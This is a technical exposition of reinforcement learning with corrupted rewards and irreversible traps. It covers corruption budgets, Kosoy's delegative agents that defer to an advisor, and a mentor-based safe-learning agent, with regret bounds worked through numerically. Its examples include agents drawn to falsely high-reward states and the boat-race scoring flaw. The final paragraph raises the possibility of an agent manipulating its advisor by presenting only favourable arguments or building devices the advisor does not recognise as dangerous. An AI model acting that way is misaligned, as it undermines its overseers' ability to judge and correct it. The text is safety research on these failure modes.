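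Corrupted labels do more damage when the objective is cautious. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* allows an adversary to flip up to $C$ labels and averages reward over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. The corruption term in its bound is proportional to $C/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this term is 20 times as large as for ordinary expected reward, while the noise term is about 4.5 times as large. The flipped labels may concern the rare bad outcomes that the objective emphasises. To limit the damage, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about before it sees their labels.

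### Passing faults and permanent flaws

With $T = 10^6$ and $C = 10^3$, the rate $\sqrt T + C$ gives an average regret of 0.002 per round. If the shower's reading is too high by 1 in every round, $C = 10^6$ and the bound is useless. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) make the same criticism of corruption budgets in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, where they note that a large deviation in a single state is enough to make regret linear.

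Schlisselberg and colleagues propose a model in which an adversary controls the transitions at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of every episode. If these steps are consecutive, regret over $K$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{K(|S||A|)^{\Lambda+1}}$, however extreme the changes are. For 25 states, five actions and a million episodes, the bound is 12.5% of the largest possible regret with one controlled step, but exceeds the largest possible regret with two. The bound helps with a permanently unreliable transition but not with a permanently false reward, because they also measure regret in the losses that the adversary sets.

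Counting corruption only in the states the agent visits doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that stayed out of the shower would use none of the budget, but the observed reward is higher there than in the kitchen, so the agent keeps returning. With a budget of 1,000, the guarantee no longer applies after 1,000 visits.

A permanent error can still fit within a useful budget if it is small. If every reading is off by at most 0.01, $C$ is at most 10,000 in a million rounds. Wei and colleagues note that a lasting error of size $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon T$ to their bounds, which is similar to the $2\varepsilon$ per step for small errors in an earlier section. The budget becomes useless when an error is both large and lasting, even if it affects only one state.

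A limit on the number of corrupt states has the opposite strengths. If one state in a thousand is permanently corrupt, the quantilising agent's average regret is at most 0.062 under the easy-environment assumption, however large the error is. But if a power surge garbles every sensor for 1,000 rounds, every state is temporarily corrupt and this bound doesn't apply, while the budget bound easily covers the surge.

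Corruption budgets therefore suit click fraud, short attacks and sensors that someone soon repairs. The boat race needs one of the other approaches because its scoring rule was wrong throughout. For faults in between, $C$ depends on how quickly people find and fix them. A sensor that breaks halfway through a million rounds can add as much as 500,000 to $C$ if nobody notices, but only 1,000 if someone repairs it within 1,000 rounds. Even then, a new 1,000-round fault every 100,000 rounds keeps $C$ at 1% of $T$, so the bound on average regret doesn't go to zero unless faults become rarer or shorter over time.

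## Letting an advisor take some of the decisions

Bounds for episodic problems assume that the agent returns to a starting state after every episode, so the harm from any mistake is limited to one episode. Most of the other guarantees require that the agent can get from any state to any other. The quantilising agent depends heavily on this assumption because it visits every state before it settles in one. If the shower door locks behind the house robot, the robot can never leave, and if the shower's reading of 1 is also false, it loses 0.9 per step for the rest of the run.

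An agent can avoid such mistakes by leaving risky decisions to an advisor who already knows how to avoid them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that the agent also needs a way to decide when to ask.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent has reached it. In the paper's example, one of two actions keeps the agent in a state with reward 1, and the other sends it to a state with reward 0 that it can never leave. A second environment swaps the two actions. Whatever the agent does on its first step, it enters the trap with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two environments, so its worst-case regret over $T$ steps is at least about $T/2$, even if every reward is correct.

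Besides ruling out traps or resetting the agent, researchers sometimes compare the agent in each episode with a policy that has made the same earlier mistakes. By this measure, an agent already in a trap has no further regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for this measure explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not on a spacecraft or in surgery.

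Someone therefore has to supply knowledge about the traps. Much of what designers know about them is intuitive and hard to write down, so Kosoy lets the agent learn it from an advisor during the run.

### When the agent delegates

At each step, the agent either picks an action itself or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor acts and the agent sees what the advisor did. The agent starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is correct. Each specifies the transition probabilities and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The agent gives them equal probability at first, then proceeds as follows:

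1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and find an optimal policy for it.
2. At each step, check the action that this policy recommends. If the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
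4. Drop any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

The check in the second step works because any action the advisor might take is safe. If the agent drops the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes only actions that pass this check, and delegates to the advisor when none do.

Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, where the reward is 0.9, and the shower door locks behind anyone who enters. The observed reward in the shower is 1, which is false in $\mu_1$ and correct in $\mu_2$. The advisor goes to the shower with probability 0.1 at each step in $\mu_2$ and never goes there in $\mu_1$. When the robot draws $\mu_2$, the best action under $\mu_2$ is to enter the shower, but the robot has not ruled out $\mu_1$, so it delegates to the advisor. If the advisor goes in, this rules out $\mu_1$, and the shower is safe. Each time the advisor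 stays in the kitchen, $\mu_2$ becomes slightly less likely.

With $\eta$ at about 0.03, the robot drops $\mu_2$ after 33 delegations and stays in the kitchen permanently. The reward sensor can't distinguish the two environments because its readings are the same in both. If $\mu_2$ is correct, the advisor has a 3% chance of never going in during those 33 steps, in which case the robot loses 0.1 per step by staying out. The threshold allows errors like this, but without it the robot could never rule out $\mu_2$ completely.

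### What the advisor has to get right

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, adds corrupt states, in which neither the reward signal nor the advisor is reliable. The agent starts in an uncorrupted state. In every uncorrupted state, the advisor must meet three conditions:

- Every action the advisor might take leads only to uncorrupted states.
- None of these actions loses long-run value, which is the best average reward the agent could still obtain over a very long horizon. Wasting one step is allowed, but entering a trap is not.
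- With probability above $\varepsilon$, the advisor takes an action that is optimal, or nearly so, for a long horizon.

There must also be a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corrupt states. This condition fails if the highest true reward is in a corrupt state, because an agent that stays out can't collect it.

The hypotheses may differ on which states are corrupt, but if a state is uncorrupted under two of them, both must assign it the same reward. The robot's hypotheses meet this requirement. Both give the kitchen 0.9, and although they differ on the shower, it is uncorrupted only under $\mu_2$. The earlier environment $\mu_3$, where the kitchen was corrupt, is impossible here because the robot starts in the kitchen.

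The proof replaces all the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single state that has no reward and no exit. The agent then avoids corruption as it would any other trap. The replacement can't overstate the agent's performance, because true rewards are never negative. It also hardly lowers the benchmark, because some nearly optimal action always avoids corruption.

In a comment on the post, Michael Cohen suggests that the result covers only environments where every state is reachable from every other, because the proof discards unreachable states. He seems to have misread the proof, which discards only states the agent can't reach from the start and so keeps any trap the agent could fall into.

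### The regret bound

Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so the agent's horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With corrupt states, average regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, which corresponds to total regret of order $n^{3/4}$ over $n$ steps. For a million steps, average regret is about 0.03 per step, compared with 0.001 if total regret grew like $\sqrt n$.

The 2019 paper gives the other factors for problems with traps but no corrupt states. For every hypothesis on the list, if that hypothesis is correct, average regret is at most

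$$C\left(N^6 \ln N \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + |A|\right)(\bar{\mathfrak t} + 1)(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4} ,$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\bar{\mathfrak t}$ measures how costly recoverable mistakes are. Kosoy has also proved a bound of this form for corrupt states, under a slightly stronger assumption about the advisor.

The fourth root comes from balancing four kinds of loss. Write $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the horizon. Averaged over the hypotheses, and ignoring constants, regret is at most

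$$N\eta + \frac{\bar{\mathfrak t}}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{h\,\eta}} + \left(|A| + \frac1\varepsilon\right)\frac{T\ln N}{h\,\eta^2} .$$

The first term is the risk of dropping the correct hypothesis, and the second is the loss from changing plans between intervals. The third is the loss from following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the fourth is the loss from delegating. If $\eta$ shrinks like $h^{-1/4}$ and $T$ grows like $h^{1/4}$, all four are of order $h^{-1/4}$, which is $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Extending the bound from the average to every hypothesis multiplies it by another factor of $N$.

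The number of delegations stays small because each one provides, on average, information of at least order $\eta\varepsilon$ about which hypothesis is correct. The agent's initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, so it needs at most about $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ delegations. An advisor who rarely takes the optimal action reveals less each time. Cutting $\varepsilon$ to a sixteenth of its value at most doubles the regret bound, but it can multiply the bound on delegations by eight.

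With two hypotheses, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\bar{\mathfrak t} = 1$ and a horizon of a million steps, the regret bound is about 0.18 and the agent delegates about 440 times, ignoring the constant $C$. A realistic model of the world would need far more than ten hypotheses, but even with ten, the regret bound stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until the horizon reaches about 55 million steps.

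### Environments already in danger

Kosoy calls the advisor assumption "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". It also requires that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe, which excludes one of the most important uses of AI, preventing a catastrophe that people can't prevent themselves.

Kosoy later relaxed the assumption by dividing the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. In a dangerous state, each step may bring a catastrophe with probability up to $\delta$ whatever anyone does, and the advisor may make a fatal mistake with similar probability. Let $\tau$ be the expected number of steps that an optimal policy needs to reach safety. If $\tau$ is much shorter than the horizon and $\delta$ is much larger than $1-\gamma$, average regret is of order

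$$\delta\,\tau^{1/4}\,(1-\gamma)^{-3/4} .$$

In one example, someone has to enter an $n$-digit binary code to prevent a catastrophe. The advisor adds and deletes digits at random. Once the right code is complete, the advisor enters it with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise deletes a digit. Entering a wrong code would be fatal, and the advisor almost never does it. For $n = 30$, the advisor needs on the order of a billion steps to find the right code. If the chance of catastrophe is $1/n^5$ per step, or one in 24 million, the advisor will almost certainly be too late. An agent with a short list of possible codes can build one directly and delegate the final step to the advisor.

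As $n$ grows and the horizon grows like $n^6$, the agent's probability of failure falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, while the advisor's approaches 1. Much of this advantage comes from the agent's list. The guarantee is weak for short codes, since $n^{-1/4}$ is still 0.43 at $n = 30$, before any constants. In safe states, the advisor must still never take an action that loses long-run value.

### Learning from a mentor without seeing rewards

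Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) does not, and it can handle infinitely many states. It never observes rewards, but it can ask a mentor what to do in its current state. The paper measures the agent's regret against the mentor instead of the best policy.

Since the agent may never see the same state twice, it has to apply the mentor's answers to similar states. The paper therefore assumes local generalisation. Let $P(s,a)$ be the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

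$$\lVert P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s')) \rVert_{\mathrm{TV}} \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert ,$$

where the left side is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Using the mentor's answer from a nearby state can therefore change what happens next only slightly.

The agent predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers. It then looks for a state within distance $r$ of the current one where it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it takes the predicted action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does as they say. It also asks at random from time to time so that its predictions keep improving.

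A wrong prediction in a familiar state adds at most $Lr$ to the expected irreversible damage. With $r = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ for $n$-dimensional states, the agent makes few enough wrong predictions that the total damage over $T$ steps is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic and other factors. Even if each unit of damage costs all the remaining reward, up to $T$, the total loss is only of order

$$T \cdot T^{-1/(2n+2)} = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} ,$$

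which is sublinear. This is the idea behind the theorem that an agent which avoids catastrophe in general also has low regret. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* had dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. The theorem also requires that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Depending on how simple the class is, the states the agent meets may also have to be reasonably spread out.

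| | Delegative agent | Agent with a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | A finite list of hypotheses | A class of possible mentor policies |
| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many, with a distance between them |
| Observed reward | Trusted outside corrupt states | Not used |
| Benchmark | The best policy | The mentor |
| Average regret over $T$ steps | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ |

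The number of questions grows at the same rate as the regret. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the agent asks about 3% of the time if states have one dimension, 10% if they have two and 53% if they have ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large. Kosoy's 2019 bound depends on the number of hypotheses and has no term linear in the number of states, contrary to what Plaut and colleagues say.

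Although the paper is about irreversible harm, its theorem also covers false rewards. The agent's behaviour doesn't depend on any reward signal, and the bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including the true one. If the mentor stays out of a corrupt shower, the robot will almost always stay out too, whatever the sensor reads. But the agent isn't guaranteed to improve on the mentor. If the mentor collects 0.5 per step when 0.9 is possible, the agent may fall short by 0.4 per step forever.

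The theorem also assumes that the mentor always answers with the action they would take, so it doesn't cover a fault that garbles the answers. The agent must also be able to measure how far a new state is from familiar ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

### Objections to relying on an advisor

A delegative agent never goes anywhere its advisor would always avoid, so it misses opportunities that only a bolder advisor would take. It can still do much better than its advisor. An advisor who takes the best action 10% of the time gets ten consecutive decisions right once in ten billion attempts, while the agent can learn to get them all right every time. A quantilizer could match this only by allowing the hidden cost to grow by a factor of up to ten billion.

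The delegative agent avoids that factor only because its advisor makes no fatal mistakes. Suppose the shower door no longer locks, and the advisor accidentally enters the corrupt shower once in a million steps. The correct hypothesis assigns this probability zero, so after one accident the robot rejects that hypothesis, concludes that the shower is safe and stays there. Kosoy accepts that real advisors avoid most corruption but not all of it, and suggests limiting how far the agent may depart from the advisor's policy, much as a quantilizer does with its base policy.

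Another fair objection is that the agent doesn't learn a better reward function. It treats the reward it is given in uncorrupted states as correct. In the boat race, an advisor could keep the agent out of the lagoon, but if the score were a poor guide everywhere, there would be no uncorrupted states and the bound would not apply.

Kosoy's earlier *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the agent learn the reward function from the advisor, but requires a much better advisor. Over a horizon of $t$ steps, the agent may delegate about $t^{2/3}$ times, so the expected loss from each of the advisor's choices must shrink faster than $t^{-2/3}$. For a million steps, that means well under 1/10,000 of the total value. The advisor must also avoid corruption as if the agent would behave in the worst possible way afterwards. The post calls this requirement "much too strong", because by then the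 agent may have learned enough to detect the corruption and continue without the advisor.

A person may also approve a plan without understanding it. If the agent builds a complicated device that the advisor doesn't recognise as dangerous, delegation offers little protection. Kosoy answers that a careful advisor wouldn't build something they didn't understand, so the agent couldn't either. To allow more ambitious plans, the advisor could write down their reasoning before acting, and the agent would have to give explanations that the advisor might have written. Kosoy doesn't think this is enough to prevent manipulation, since the agent could present every argument for a plan and none against it.
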